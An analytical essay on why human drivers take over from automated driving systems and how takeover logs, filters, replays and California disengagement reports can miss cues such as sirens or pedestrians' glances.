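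A driver can also be right to take over while believing that the car would probably have coped. Let *p* be the probability that the car fails, *C* the harm if it does, and *c* the small harm of a needless takeover. If taking over would prevent the failure's harm, it is worthwhile whenever *p* × *C* is greater than *c*. For example, if a crash is 10,000 times as bad as a needless takeover, taking over is worthwhile whenever the chance of a crash exceeds one in 10,000. Most takeovers by a driver who follows this rule will turn out to have been unnecessary.

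Some of the Tesla owners appear to have reasoned this way. Nordhoff and De Winter use the category of anticipated failure for cases where the driver takes over before the car can attempt the manoeuvre. One driver was "pretty sure" that the car would stop behind slowing traffic but braked first about 80% of the time because the car braked so late. Another used the accelerator to get through gaps in oncoming traffic rather than wait to see whether the car would speed up enough. Nordhoff and De Winter point out that some of these interventions may have been unnecessary, since nobody knows what the car would have done. Such a takeover shows that the driver thought the risk was too high, but not necessarily that the driver expected the car to fail, so labelling it a software failure overstates the evidence.

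### Passengers and other drivers

Passengers influenced many of the owners. Some had partners who refused to ride with FSD Beta on, and one driver's wife had said that using it again with her in the car would be grounds for divorce. Objections this strong mostly stop drivers from turning the system on, so they reduce automated driving without adding many takeovers. A passenger who gasps or grabs the door handle halfway through a turn is more likely to cause a takeover.

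A passenger may also notice something the driver has missed. One owner took over to avoid an object in the road only after a fiancé pointed it out. According to the owner, the car's display showed nothing there. A cabin microphone would have recorded the warning and when it came, so this cue would be much easier to recover than a driver's memory of last week's failure. The company would need permission to record conversations in the car, which is simpler to get from employees than from owners and their families.

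Takeovers made to avoid embarrassment can be especially misleading in the log. One driver saw a woman standing at a corner with her dog and switched off FSD Beta before the turn. The driver thought the car would probably not hit her, but worried that it would turn badly and make the driver look foolish. An engineer would see a pedestrian near the car's path and a takeover just before the turn, and would very likely file it as a takeover to protect a pedestrian. This error is harder to notice than the gap in the fire station log, where an engineer can at least tell that the explanation is missing.

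Other owners took over because they expected people behind to become confused or angry. One said that most of their interventions were about how other drivers would feel when the car crept forward. These concerns were partly about safety. An impatient driver may overtake dangerously, and several owners worried that someone would run into them when the car braked for no reason. If the test car has rear-facing sensors, a developer can check whether takeovers become more frequent when another vehicle follows closely. An increase would show that the vehicle behind matters, but not whether the safety driver feared a collision or the other driver's anger.

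### Haste, pleasure and distrust

Some reasons for driving manually have little to do with the road. Owners in a hurry drove themselves because FSD Beta was more cautious than they were, and one didn't use it when getting a sandwich during a 15-minute break. Others switched it off to enjoy driving a mountain road or to accelerate hard from a traffic light. Tired drivers sometimes turned it off because they found supervising it more demanding than driving.

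These reasons support the sceptical view that in many takeovers the car had all the information it needed and the driver simply wanted something else. Recordings of everyday driving also support this view considerably. American Press' *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation* (2021) describes research led by Pnina Gershon at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which observed people using a hands-free system. Gershon had expected drivers to switch the automation on when it became available and leave it on until they left the highway. Instead, they averaged 9.98 "interventions/transactions" per drive, though it is unclear whether this includes handing control back to the car. According to American Press, the drivers took over because they preferred to drive, not in response to danger.

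Nordhoff and De Winter interpret the same research slightly differently. They say drivers took over to perform manoeuvres that the automation couldn't manage, such as passing the vehicle in front. In this interpretation, drivers were responding to a known limit of the system, not acting on personal preference. Neither interpretation has drivers reacting to a cue on the road that the car had missed.

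Other studies of everyday driving also find that most takeovers are undramatic. Yang and colleagues cite *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2020) for the point that takeovers started by drivers are normally less safety-critical than those started by the system. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* uses 290 cases in which drivers switched off Autopilot in non-critical highway situations to model how long drivers look in each direction and where they look next. Glance records could also help explain individual takeovers. For example, a long look in the mirror before a takeover suggests, but doesn't prove, that the driver was concerned about the vehicle behind.

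Drivers also do some tasks themselves when the automation is available. *Characterizing the use of Tesla's Auto Lane Change Feature in Driver-Initiated Maneuvers* (2022) covers 5,154 lane changes by 19 drivers. The drivers changed lanes by hand more often than they let the car do it, even though they used Autopilot more than they drove manually. The counts don't show whether they distrusted the feature, found it slow or liked changing lanes themselves.

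When a driver takes over because they dislike the car's behaviour, the trigger may be visible in the log, because the car records its own movement. In Yang and colleagues' data, a small group of drivers took over from Super Cruise in slow traffic and then accelerated strongly. In the ten seconds before these takeovers, the car had slowed by an average of 11.5 mph, compared with 3.1 mph before the uneventful ones. The researchers suggest that the drivers were reacting to unwanted braking.

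Bodily discomfort can also prompt a takeover. One owner in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* had chosen the gentlest driving mode for his wife's comfort, but the car held its speed so steadily on curved ramps that he felt seasick and took over. The log could include the sideways acceleration that caused his nausea, but not the nausea itself. A developer who found many takeovers at the same level of acceleration could make the car slow down without learning that people felt ill.

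Distrust is harder to classify. A driver who has seen the car miss the same turn four times has learned something about the software. Another owner in the same study used certain features less after reading a news report about a crash, from which she could learn little about how her own car would behave on her own roads. Both might say that they "didn't trust it". A company could partly separate these kinds of distrust by tracking takeovers at one place across several software updates. If takeovers become rarer once tests show that the car handles the place better, the drivers' distrust was probably based on its performance; if their frequency doesn't change, habit is a more likely explanation.

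I find no good reason to think that hidden cues explain most owners' takeovers, and the evidence from highways suggests otherwise.

The sceptical view is less well supported for city streets, because over 90% of the takeovers that Yang and colleagues studied happened on freeways or other highways. Those roads have few of the pedestrians' glances, school gates and blocked driveways that test fleets in cities encounter every day.

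### From owners to safety drivers

Safety drivers have fewer personal reasons to take over than private drivers do. Their employer pays them to let the car drive, so they should almost never take over for the pleasure of driving, and they are not usually late for an appointment. They also tend to know their test routes, so they are less likely to be nervous about unfamiliar roads. Embarrassment probably still prompts some takeovers, since other motorists can honk at a test car too.

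Anticipation carries over most clearly. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, report that the drivers interviewed by Chu and colleagues also steered and braked in anticipation, took over early and relied heavily on what they heard informally from colleagues. Mukherjee and colleagues stress that the drivers did so out of necessity, to cope with faulty algorithms and unpredictable cars, and not because they preferred to drive. Their motive differs from that of the owners who switched off Autopilot for fun.

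Safety drivers can take over because a colleague has warned them about a problem, which the car's sensors don't detect. Owners are less likely to get such warnings, although some find them on forums. Suppose one safety driver mentions over lunch that the new software brakes late at a certain roundabout, and that afternoon a second driver takes over on the first approach to it. An engineer would find no earlier takeover by the second driver at that roundabout, and the car has no record of the conversation. The company can learn about the warning only by asking, or by getting drivers to write such warnings down where engineers can read them.

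Professional drivers may still be overcautious. Chu and colleagues describe them as front-line workers forced to take on risks that have built up in the industry. Drivers in that position have a good reason to take over early, whatever they think of the software. Their training and experience should make their distrust better informed than a car owner's, but the interviews didn't compare their judgements with what the cars would have done.

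Mukherjee and colleagues cite Stilgoe's argument that people who work around a system's weaknesses can also hide them from its manufacturer. If every safety driver brakes before the troublesome roundabout, the company never records the car braking late there. To find out whether the fault is still present, the company has to reproduce the roundabout in simulation or on a closed track, or ask a driver to brake a little later, which is hard to justify on a public road.

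## How a takeover is recorded and sorted

Engineers can learn from a takeover only if recording software detects it and saves a clip, and a person or program then decides the clip is worth studying. Information can be lost at any of these steps. At the fire station, for example, the safety driver hears the siren and judges that it is getting closer before the log of pedals and system states records anything.

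Companies keep most of their takeover logs private, so the clearest public example is ADAS-TO, the dataset that Wang and Zhou analysed. Its 16,446 clips come from 364 drivers of Level 2 cars, not from safety drivers, but a company's recording software must also detect, time and store takeovers. The paper *ADAS-TO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier edition of the dataset, with 15,659 clips, and explains more of the sorting.

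### What a clip contains

The drivers used a small device that sits behind the windscreen and runs openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. In about two-thirds of the clips the car's factory system was driving and the device only recorded. Each clip runs from ten seconds before the automation switched off to ten seconds after, and contains:

- a video of the road ahead, at 20 frames per second
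- the car's speed, acceleration and steering angle, and the driver's use of the pedals and wheel
- the automation's on and off states, its alerts, its planned speeds and its commands to the car
- the lane lines, and the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead
- readings from motion sensors, with calibration data
- labels for the car, the driver, the drive and the time of the takeover

The list includes no sound, and most of the videos probably have none either. *openpilot 0.10* (comma.ai, 2025) announced an option, off by default, to record microphone audio in the dashcam video. The ADAS-TO recordings go back to December 2019, so most of the period they cover came before this option existed.

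Sound can also be lost after the car has recorded it. *DriveDNA-Sample* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a related dataset by some of the same researchers, contains no audio because they removed the microphone tracks that came with some of the recordings. They list this as a privacy measure, which is sensible because a cabin microphone also picks up conversations. But removing the tracks also removes any sirens they contained from the published clips.

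ADAS-TO's files also have no cabin video, no map coordinates and no field for the driver's reason. A researcher therefore can't see the driver check a mirror, or easily find other takeovers at the same spot. The dataset was built to study how drivers brake and steer, so these omissions aren't flaws. But a system trained only on these files could learn about a siren, a passenger's gasp or a troublesome street only through any traces they left in the video and the car's motion.

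### When the takeover begins

The recording software detects a takeover when the automation goes from on to off. In the edition that Wang and colleagues describe, the automation had to be on for at least one second and then off for at least one second, and the software ignored interruptions shorter than half a second. This prevents electrical glitches from counting as takeovers. Because the software detects only takeovers that switch the automation off, it records no clip when a driver presses the accelerator to hurry through a gap in a car where doing so leaves the automation on.

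The software can search backwards from the moment of disengagement to find the driver's first movement. Wang and Zhou looked for the start of the first brake press or steering movement, counting steering only if the wheel was turning faster than two degrees per second. This method doesn't detect a foot hovering over the brake, although a driver who has heard a siren may well hold it there for several seconds.

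The median gap of 0.08 seconds between this first movement and the disengagement is uncertain. In the earlier edition, 61.7% of the clips stored signals only ten times a second, so readings were 0.1 seconds apart, longer than the gap. Wang and Zhou acknowledge that such small differences depend partly on how the signals are timed and processed.

Even a perfect measurement of the driver's first movement would give only the latest time at which the cue could have reached them, not the earliest. One driver may brake as soon as they hear a siren, while another may hear it six seconds earlier and wait to see whether the car slows by itself. If both press the brake at the same place, their logs look the same.

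In experiments, researchers can avoid this problem by sounding an alert and measuring how long the driver takes to respond. Wang and Zhou cite work by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers in non-critical situations took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. These times don't transfer directly to a siren, which isn't an instruction to take over, but their range suggests that an engineer can't find the cue by subtracting a standard reaction time from the time of the takeover.

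Wang and colleagues give each clip a "primary trigger", meaning the first control the driver used. The brake came first in 39.6% of clips, steering in 25.3% and the accelerator in 13.5%, while in 7.9% several controls registered together. This label records how the driver took over but not why, so someone who reads "trigger" as "cause" will think the dataset explains far more than it does.

The remaining 13.7% are labeled "system" because the software detected no pedal or steering input close to the disengagement. But a driver who hears a siren and cancels with a button leaves no such input, so this rule would attribute the disengagement to the system, and nobody would think to ask what the driver had noticed.

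### Searching the video for a cause

Wang and colleagues examined the seconds before the most dangerous-looking takeovers to try to work out what had gone wrong. They selected 285 clips in which the car was about to reach the vehicle ahead (a time to collision under 3 seconds) or was following it very closely (a time headway under 0.8 seconds). Time to collision is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, and time headway is the same distance divided by the car's own speed.

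They then gave a vision-language model (an AI system that interprets images and text) three frames from each clip, taken five, three and one seconds before the driver first intervened. The model also received the car's speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead. In 59.3% of the clips, it found a useful visual cue, such as brake lights, at least three seconds before the takeover. In nearly all of these (57.2% of the total), the cue was already visible at five seconds. That was the earliest frame the model received, so the cue may have appeared much earlier, and the analysis doesn't show when the driver noticed it.

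The model attributed 223 of the 285 clips to traffic, 38 to poor infrastructure such as faded lane markings, and 24 to conditions such as glare or wet roads, so every clip received a visible explanation. This is reasonable for takeovers in which another vehicle was dangerously close. But if applied to all takeovers, a procedure with no category for "nothing visible explains this" would have to attribute the fire-station takeover to something visible, such as a damp road or a parked van.

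To guard against invented answers, the researchers ran the model three times on each clip and then had it reconcile the results. This catches answers that vary between runs, but a siren missing from the clip is missing from all three runs, and the model could give the same wrong explanation each time.

### Reason codes and notes

A company that employs its drivers can ask them why they took over. The driver can pick a reason code from a short list after each takeover, or leave a written or spoken note.

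A code is quick to enter and easy to count, but it can preserve only the distinctions that whoever wrote the list thought of. If the list is "perception", "planning", "other road user" and "precaution", the driver at the fire station could reasonably choose either of the last two. Both are accurate, but "precaution" leaves out the siren, and "other road user" may lead an engineer to search the video for a vehicle that never appeared in it. Using the cause categories from a regulator's form would not help if the form has no category for things the car failed to record.

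A spoken note can record the actual cue, such as "Siren, somewhere left, couldn't see it." This takes about three seconds to say, and the driver can say it without looking away from the road. A driver who waits until the end of the shift to type up a dozen takeovers will probably remember a near miss better than a siren that turned out not to matter. A driver who speaks at once can still name the wrong cue, but has less time to construct an explanation.

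Owners can also send notes if they have a way to do so. With *openpilot 0.10*, a driver could share a link to a drive with a short description, and a program would turn the two into a report with a video clip, keeping the description and the recording together. But drivers have to volunteer these reports, and they are more likely to report the car doing something alarming than their own decision to slow down for a sound.

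### Deciding which takeovers matter

A fleet may produce far more takeovers than its engineers can review, so software usually has to make a first selection. Wang and colleagues divided takeovers into planned ones, in which the driver wanted to turn, change lanes or stop, and forced ones, in which the driver reacted to a risk or to a limit of the system. Their program checks each clip against rules based on the indicator, the steering, the speed and the road. It counts a clip as forced if it matches none of the rules for planned takeovers.

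Four experts checked 500 of the clips by watching the video alongside the signals, and the program's labels matched their verdicts on 84.0%. The program was right about 90.2% of the takeovers it classed as planned and 77.1% of those it classed as forced. Most disagreements involved a manoeuvre that coincided with a risk, such as a lane change that looked like a reaction to nearby traffic. The researchers consider such cases inherently ambiguous unless someone observes the driver's intention directly.

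These rules can go badly wrong, putting two takeovers prompted by the same kind of cue in opposite groups. If a siren comes from behind, the driver may indicate, pull over to the kerb and stop. The program counts a stop for the driver's own convenience as planned, so it may well group this takeover with those of drivers who stopped to answer the phone. If the siren comes from ahead and the driver only brakes, the takeover will probably count as forced.

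The braking driver's clip would still not be among the 285 critical cases. The software can calculate a time to collision or a headway only when there is a vehicle ahead, and the crossing at the fire station is empty.

Wang and Zhou relied more on human reviewers, who watched every clip in the main analysis. Their labels describe the visible situation around a takeover. If a driver brakes on a clear road and then carries on, the clip would plausibly stay in the sample as an ordinary lane-keeping event. A clip with a hidden cue may therefore be discarded, or it can stay in the dataset with nothing to show that the cause of the takeover is missing.

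Reviewers sometimes disagreed even about the visible situation. When the team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, the two sets matched in 79.4% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.53, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Trained reviewers with the video in front of them disagreed this often about whether a driver was turning or following the road, so they are unlikely to do better at judging what the driver was thinking.

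Wang and Zhou chose safety-critical takeovers for closer review using nine indicators, including braking harder than 5 m/s², a time to collision below two seconds and an unusually fast turn of the steering wheel. These are good ways to find near-crashes, but a driver who slows gently for a siren meets none of them. The earlier a driver reacts to a cue like this, the fewer indicators the takeover will meet.

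### Replaying the takeover without the driver

The indicators measure what happened, including the driver's own response, but an engineer usually wants to know what the car would have done if left alone. Counterfactual replay is the standard attempt at an answer. It works roughly as follows:

1. The engineer chooses a moment a few seconds before the takeover and loads the logged positions and speeds of the car and everything around it into a simulator.
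2. The simulator leaves out the driver's braking and steering and lets the driving software control the simulated car.
3. The other road users move too, either along their recorded paths or under the control of models that react to the simulated car.
4. The simulation runs past the moment of the takeover, and software checks whether the car hits something, comes too close to it or breaks a traffic rule.
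5. If so, the engineer scores the takeover as necessary. If not, it counts as unnecessary.

Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, published results of this kind in its 2015 report to the California DMV. According to Robohub's *Google’s detailed intervention rates reveal the real unsolved problem of robocars* (2016), the company counted 13 "simulated contacts", cases in which the car would have hit something if the safety driver had not intervened. Two involved traffic cones, and reckless driving by others caused three. The count is far too old to apply to current cars, but the definition shows how the method works. A simulated contact requires an object to hit, so a takeover prompted by a siren can't count as one unless a sensor recorded the emergency vehicle.

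The choice in step 3 has a large effect. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for improving driving software from takeovers and describes a problem with each option. Road users who follow their recorded paths can't react when the simulated car behaves differently from the real one, but those who do react may never do the thing that prompted the takeover.

Replaying other road users' recorded paths in simulation can make a takeover look more necessary than it was. Suppose a safety driver slows down near a pedestrian, who crosses because the car is slowing. In the replay, the simulated car keeps its speed and the pedestrian still steps out at the recorded moment, so the two collide. The real pedestrian would probably have waited at the kerb for a car that wasn't slowing.

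A hidden cue causes the opposite error, as with the fire engine missing from the log, and a more realistic simulator wouldn't change this. An engineer who knew about the siren could add a fire engine to some of the runs, vary its direction, and see whether the car gave way. This would test the driver's decision much better than a single run with an empty crossing, but the engineer would need a sound recording or a note to know about the siren.

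A replay can also omit something visible in the video. The mismatches Wang and Zhou found between the video and the logged signals affected 97 of the 323 takeovers in which the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead. If an engineer builds the replay from signals that omit that vehicle, the simulated car will drive through the space the vehicle occupied. The simulator will report no collision, and a takeover that may have prevented a crash will look unnecessary. In these cases, the engineer can at least correct the replay by checking the video or running newer perception software on it.

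In a related simulation, Wang and Zhou replaced the automation with a model of a human driver. They fitted the model to how people braked after taking over, and used it to estimate how a person would have driven during the last second of automated driving. They compared how fast the real and simulated cars were closing on the vehicle ahead, relative to the remaining gap. Takeovers were more likely when the real car was closing faster than the simulated one. When it closed an extra 1% of the gap per second, the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher.

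This suggests that many drivers respond to motion that the car has recorded, which fits the sceptical view of hidden cues. But the comparison only slightly improved the prediction of individual takeovers, raising the model's score from 0.756 to 0.765, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The analysis also covered only cases with a tracked vehicle ahead, where a visible cause was most likely. Hidden cues may explain some of what the model failed to predict, but so may habit, impatience and measurement error.

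### Tracing a takeover back to a moving object

Zhou and colleagues wanted software to find the reason for a takeover without a human reviewer. Using recordings from robotaxi tests in Beijing and Guangzhou, they sorted 2,843 disengagements into types, then recreated examples in CARLA, a driving simulator. The recordings their method uses contain the positions and speeds of the car and the objects around it, along with a detailed map, but no video or sound.

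The program starts at the moment of the takeover and works back towards the start of the recording. It checks whether each object's movement was out of distribution, meaning that the driving software had rarely encountered such movement in training. A model trained on the software's past experience generates 1,000 predictions of where the object will be one second later. The program turns these into a probability distribution and uses it to find the probability of the object's actual position. If that probability is below 0.01%, the program classes the movement as out of distribution.

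The program then defines the reason for the takeover as every object that moved unusually, from the first unusual movement until the driver intervened. In one example, this period began when a pedestrian sped up, although past data suggested the pedestrian would give way. If no object moved unusually, the program classes the takeover as "casual" and discards it.

The method therefore assumes that the reason for a takeover is a moving object. Zhou and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, arguing that most takeovers caused by a failure of the driving software involve moving objects. They also assume that before the driver intervenes, the reason has already occurred and made the car drive badly. This holds when a driver brakes because the car failed to, but not in a precautionary takeover, which happens before the car has done anything wrong.

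At the fire station, if the few vehicles in view are moving normally, the program will find no reason for the takeover and discard the case, just as it would if the driver had taken over out of boredom.

If something else in the scene happened to move oddly, the car may learn a false lesson, which is worse than learning nothing from a discarded case. For example, a cyclist might swerve around a drain two seconds before the driver brakes for the siren. The program would identify the cyclist as the reason for the takeover and build training simulations around the swerve. From these, the car might learn to brake for cyclists who pose no threat to it.

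The hidden cue can occasionally cause an unusual movement. If another driver hears the same siren and pulls over sharply, the program may pick out that car. The safety driver reacted to the siren, not the car, but learning to slow down when other drivers suddenly pull over would still be useful.

One test in *DRARL* gives some idea of how the program would treat hidden cues. The researchers took 2,400 frames of normal driving and treated each as if the driver had taken over for no reason. The program classified 2,221 of these takeovers (92.5%) as having no reason and attributed the other 179 to some object. A takeover for a siren in ordinary traffic would look much like one of these frames, so the program would probably discard most such takeovers and attribute a minority to the wrong object.

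The other test recreates a hidden cue almost exactly. The researchers put rubbish in the simulated car's path that its perception system ignored, and had a second program that could detect the rubbish act as the safety driver and stop the car. In 568 of 600 frames (94.7%), the method found no reason for the stop. Zhou and colleagues count this as a success because the planner was not at fault, and retraining it would not help it avoid an object missing from its input. That is right for a team that works only on the planner, but the car still can't detect the rubbish, so someone has to pass the case to the perception team.

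The researchers also tried counting only objects within 20 metres, which cut the mistakes on normal driving from 179 to 7. But a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 20 metres in less than a second and a half, and good safety drivers often react to things much farther away. The restriction would therefore prevent some false explanations but leave some takeovers unexplained.

### The case for discarding takeovers

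Filtering can be reasonable even if it discards some justified takeovers. A driver who brakes on a clear road out of boredom or nervousness gives the learning system an example of braking on a clear road. After enough of these examples, the car may start to brake for no reason, which annoys passengers and risks a rear-end collision. A developer who can't distinguish these takeovers from those where the driver heard a siren may reasonably exclude both from training.

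Zhou and colleagues checked their results for this sort of overcaution. They trained on fewer than 5% of the recreated takeovers of two types: a pedestrian or cyclist rushing across the road, and a vehicle overtaking and cutting in sharply. Their tests included similar dangerous cases and harmless variations, such as a pedestrian who sped up only slightly. To pass, the car had to get through without hitting anything or getting stuck.

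| Training method | Crossing: collisions | Crossing: passes | Cut-in: collisions | Cut-in: passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying the logs directly | 45% | 55% | 42% | 58% |
| DRARL with a random start for the reason | 12% | 49% | 35% | 50% |
| DRARL | 0% | 82% | 6% | 81% |

A wrong explanation can cause the system to get stuck. The version with a random start did so in 39% of the crossing cases and 15% of the cut-ins, which the researchers interpret as excessive caution. The full method did much better on crossings, although subtraction suggests that it still got stuck in about 18% of them and in about 13% of the cut-ins. The cut-in figure is hardly lower than with a random start, so most of the improvement there came from avoiding collisions.

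The researchers also tried starting the simulations at the moment of the takeover. This brought almost no improvement because the car had already made its mistake, so training had to begin earlier. A developer who does not know when a cue occurred and uses the driver's first movement instead will therefore tend to start too late.

These results are good evidence that the method works for takeovers with a visible, moving cause, at least in simulation. They are weaker evidence for discarding the rest, because none of the comparisons trained one system with the "casual" takeovers and another without them, so the filter's benefit is untested. The random-start result doesn't settle whether the filter helps either. That version passed fewer cases than direct replay of the logs but had fewer collisions, and both versions trained on the takeovers.

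A developer could keep these takeovers out of training by labelling them "unexplained" instead of deleting them or calling them "casual". That label would be more accurate, and would leave open whether the driver, the perception system or nobody was at fault. A reviewer could then watch the video to identify a visible cause, such as rubbish. If the cause was a siren, someone would have to ask the driver, preferably on the same day.

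## What disengagement reports and analyses say about causes

Companies rarely publish their takeover logs. Most public data on why safety drivers take over comes from reports that California has required since 2014. In these reports, companies usually give the cause of each disengagement in a phrase or a sentence. Researchers who read them have no video or sensor data to check them against. They learn about a siren only if the safety driver mentioned it and the company included it in the report.

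### What companies had to report

Companies with permits to test automated cars on California's public roads reported their disengagements once a year. According to *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, each entry listed the company, the date, the vehicle, the type of road, and whether the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had started the disengagement. In the last field, the company described the facts that had caused it.

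The list records the location of each takeover only as a "street", with no street name or time of day. A reader therefore can't look for repeated takeovers at one junction, as a company can in its own logs.

The reports also covered only part of the driving. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), companies didn't have to report disengagements from cars operating under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. The reports left out simulation, private roads, testing in other states, and systems below Level 3, so they don't include takeovers by owners of Level 2 cars.

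The latest reports cover December 2024 to November 2025, when cars with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles in the state. Nearly half of those miles (4.192 million) were driverless, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing. No safety driver could have taken over during those miles, because nobody was in the driver's seat.

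The DMV announced the mileage without a statewide total of disengagements, but figures for individual companies show how hard the counts are to interpret. According to DMV data cited by Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, the robotaxi developer Nuro recorded 244 disengagements in 157,561 miles in 2025, compared with 103 in 210,544 miles the year before. Its rate per mile roughly tripled. The counts don't show whether the software got worse, Nuro moved to harder streets, or it told its drivers to take over sooner. The DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

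### Who wrote the cause

The DMV supplied no list of causes. Khan and colleagues found that safety drivers described the causes in response to their employers' prompts. The prompts varied widely in detail, and some changed between 2022 and 2023.

Many drivers seem to have had little choice of wording, or companies may have standardised it afterwards. The 14,778 reports from 2022 and 2023 contain at most 542 different descriptions, so each appears about 27 times on average. Apple filed 73% of the reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023. Bosch, which was new in 2023, contributed 45% of that year's different descriptions. A standard phrase, like a reason code, may poorly describe a takeover prompted by a siren, and readers could not tell this from the public report.

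Companies also chose which disengagements to report. Khan and colleagues, citing a Forbes article, describe how Waymo used counterfactual replay to leave out disengagements where nothing bad would have happened without the takeover. A takeover prompted by a siren could therefore go unreported if the fire engine turned the other way. Waymo's engineers might still know about the siren because its cars have microphones, but the public wouldn't learn of it from the reports.

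A driver's description may be wrong even when the company publishes it faithfully. In a simulator study of 40 people, *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favaro, Eurich and colleagues, 2019), the researchers switched off the automation and told participants to take control. In response, 78% first steered and accelerated, and about a third of these later remembered braking. The participants were responding to an alarm, unlike a safety driver who decides to take over, and they lacked a safety driver's training. Still, if people can misremember which pedal they pressed, they may also misremember what prompted them to take over.

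The earliest disengagement reports, which seven companies filed at the start of 2016, included takeover times. Lv, Cao and colleagues (2018) examined these reports in *Analysis of Autopilot Disengagements Occurring During Autonomous Vehicle Testing*. Most of the times ran from an alert to the driver's response, so they had no obvious meaning when the driver acted without an alert. Nissan entered zero seconds whenever the driver overrode the system. Volkswagen reported one takeover time of 14,284 seconds, or nearly four hours, which Lv and colleagues excluded along with two others.

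### Entries that could conceal a cue

Some entries are so broad that they could describe almost any cause. Zhang and colleagues print a sample in which Waymo described a 2017 disengagement as "Disengage for a software discrepancy", which doesn't identify the discrepancy or what the safety driver saw. Uber's phrase "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion" would cover both the fire-station takeover and a takeover by a driver who was bored.

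Other entries name a visible object but may omit the cue. Lv and colleagues list "To give extra space for a cyclist" among the precautionary interventions in Delphi's report. The cyclist may simply have been close. The driver may also have expected a turn after seeing the cyclist look over a shoulder, a cue the entry leaves out. "Precautionary intervention due to pedestrian traffic", also from Delphi's report, could cover a crowded crossing, one pedestrian's wave, or a driver who knew that a school was about to let out.

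One of Nissan's entries is more informative because it describes a driver who braked because the car seemed slow to decelerate. This at least separates what the driver noticed from what the driver did, and an engineer can compare it with the log to see when the car began to slow down.

Lv and colleagues found emergency vehicles among the causes that Delphi and Google reported, and noted that Google had proposed a system for detecting and responding to them. A developer can act on a cause that specific, but "emergency vehicle" doesn't show whether the driver heard a siren or saw the lights. A developer would need to know this to choose between a microphone and better camera software.

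### How researchers sorted the causes

*Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) summarises some of the earlier schemes for grouping these descriptions. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016) sorted them into system failures, infrastructure problems, and outside factors such as weather and other road users. A siren would probably count as an outside factor, though that category doesn't separate what the car sensed from what it missed. Favaro, Eurich and Nader (2018) studied what triggered disengagements and how often they happened, and Seegert and colleagues cite them among the critics of inconsistent reporting.

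Four later or more detailed analyses can be compared on who initiated the disengagements and where takeovers triggered by cues outside the vehicle's sensors might have been counted. The figures for Boggs, Arvin and Khattak (2020) come from Khan and colleagues.

| Analysis | Reports | Started by people | Where a hidden cue might be filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Seven companies, 2014–2015 | About 20% at Google | Emergencies; precautionary intervention |
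| Boggs and colleagues | 5,731 disengagements, 2014–2018 | 75% | Environment and other road users |
| Zhang and colleagues | 9,511 entries with a known initiator, 2014–2020 | 82% | Test driver; other drivers and vehicles; environment |
| Khan and colleagues | 14,778 disengagements, 2022–2023 | 86% | Factors outside the driving system |

The Google figure is an inference. Lv and colleagues give the causes of Google's system-initiated disengagements as percentages, which are consistent with a total of 272. That leaves 69 of the 341 disengagements initiated by test drivers.

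The analyses cover different companies and exclude different reports, so the rise in the drivers' share of disengagements doesn't show that drivers became more cautious. As cars improve, the software may also disengage less often, which would raise the drivers' share even if they took over no more than before.

None of the schemes has a category for causes that the car failed to sense. Boggs and colleagues come closest for sirens, since their group for the environment and other road users includes emergency vehicles. A pedestrian's glance could go in the same group under "other road users", but a driver's knowledge of a street has no obvious place unless the driver mentioned a visible feature such as roadworks. Khan and colleagues left emergency vehicles out of their scheme because the descriptions from 2022–2023 didn't clearly mention any. Safety drivers across a whole state are unlikely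 to have stopped taking over for emergency vehicles, so companies were probably filing these takeovers under something else.

Researchers also discarded the vaguest reports. Boggs and colleagues began with 159,840 disengagements and removed about 147,000 from two companies that had described every human-initiated one as "operator takeover". They also removed cases where the company couldn't determine the cause. Zhang and colleagues excluded Apple and Uber for repetitive entries, and dropped descriptions shorter than five words. Excluding repeated phrases makes sense in a study of stated causes because they contain nothing to analyse, but the five-word minimum would also have excluded a driver's note such as "Heard a siren".

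Totals for the reports with a known cause can depend heavily on one company. Khan and colleagues found that the most common cause among these reports in 2022 and 2023, at 24%, was a wrong prediction of what another road user would do. Their percentages for each company imply that Apple filed about 97% of the wrong-prediction reports. At least half of Waymo's reports concerned control in both years, while at least 90% of those from Motional, another robotaxi developer, concerned hardware, software or general system performance. The cars may have had different weaknesses, but differences this large probably also reflect each company's vocabulary.

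Language models can now sort the descriptions quickly. Khan and colleagues gave Google's Gemini Pro examples from 2022 and had it classify the 2023 reports. It matched the human reviewers on 95% of all reports, but on only 78% of distinct descriptions. The reviewers had read the same short descriptions, so agreement with them doesn't establish that a category is the real cause. If a company wrote "planning issue" for a takeover prompted by a siren, the model and the reviewers would both misclassify the cause.

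### Presumed faults and feelings

A "perception discrepancy" is a difference between the car's representation of the scene and the scene itself. Reporting one requires a judgement that the car got something wrong, but the driver may have reacted to something else. For example, a driver might brake on hearing a shout just as the software misplaces a parked van by half a metre. An engineer who finds that error could truthfully report a perception discrepancy, although the driver never noticed it.

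Another reason the phrase fits a siren poorly is that if the car has no outside microphone, its perception software may have handled everything it received correctly. An engineer who looks for a misdetected object won't find one, because the problem is the missing microphone.

The same problem affects Apple's many prediction reports. A safety driver might see a pedestrian glance at the car and lean forward, and take over because the car still predicts that the pedestrian will wait. "Incorrect prediction" fairly describes the car's error, but if the prediction software receives only positions and speeds, retraining it on this case may not help because its input didn't include the glance.

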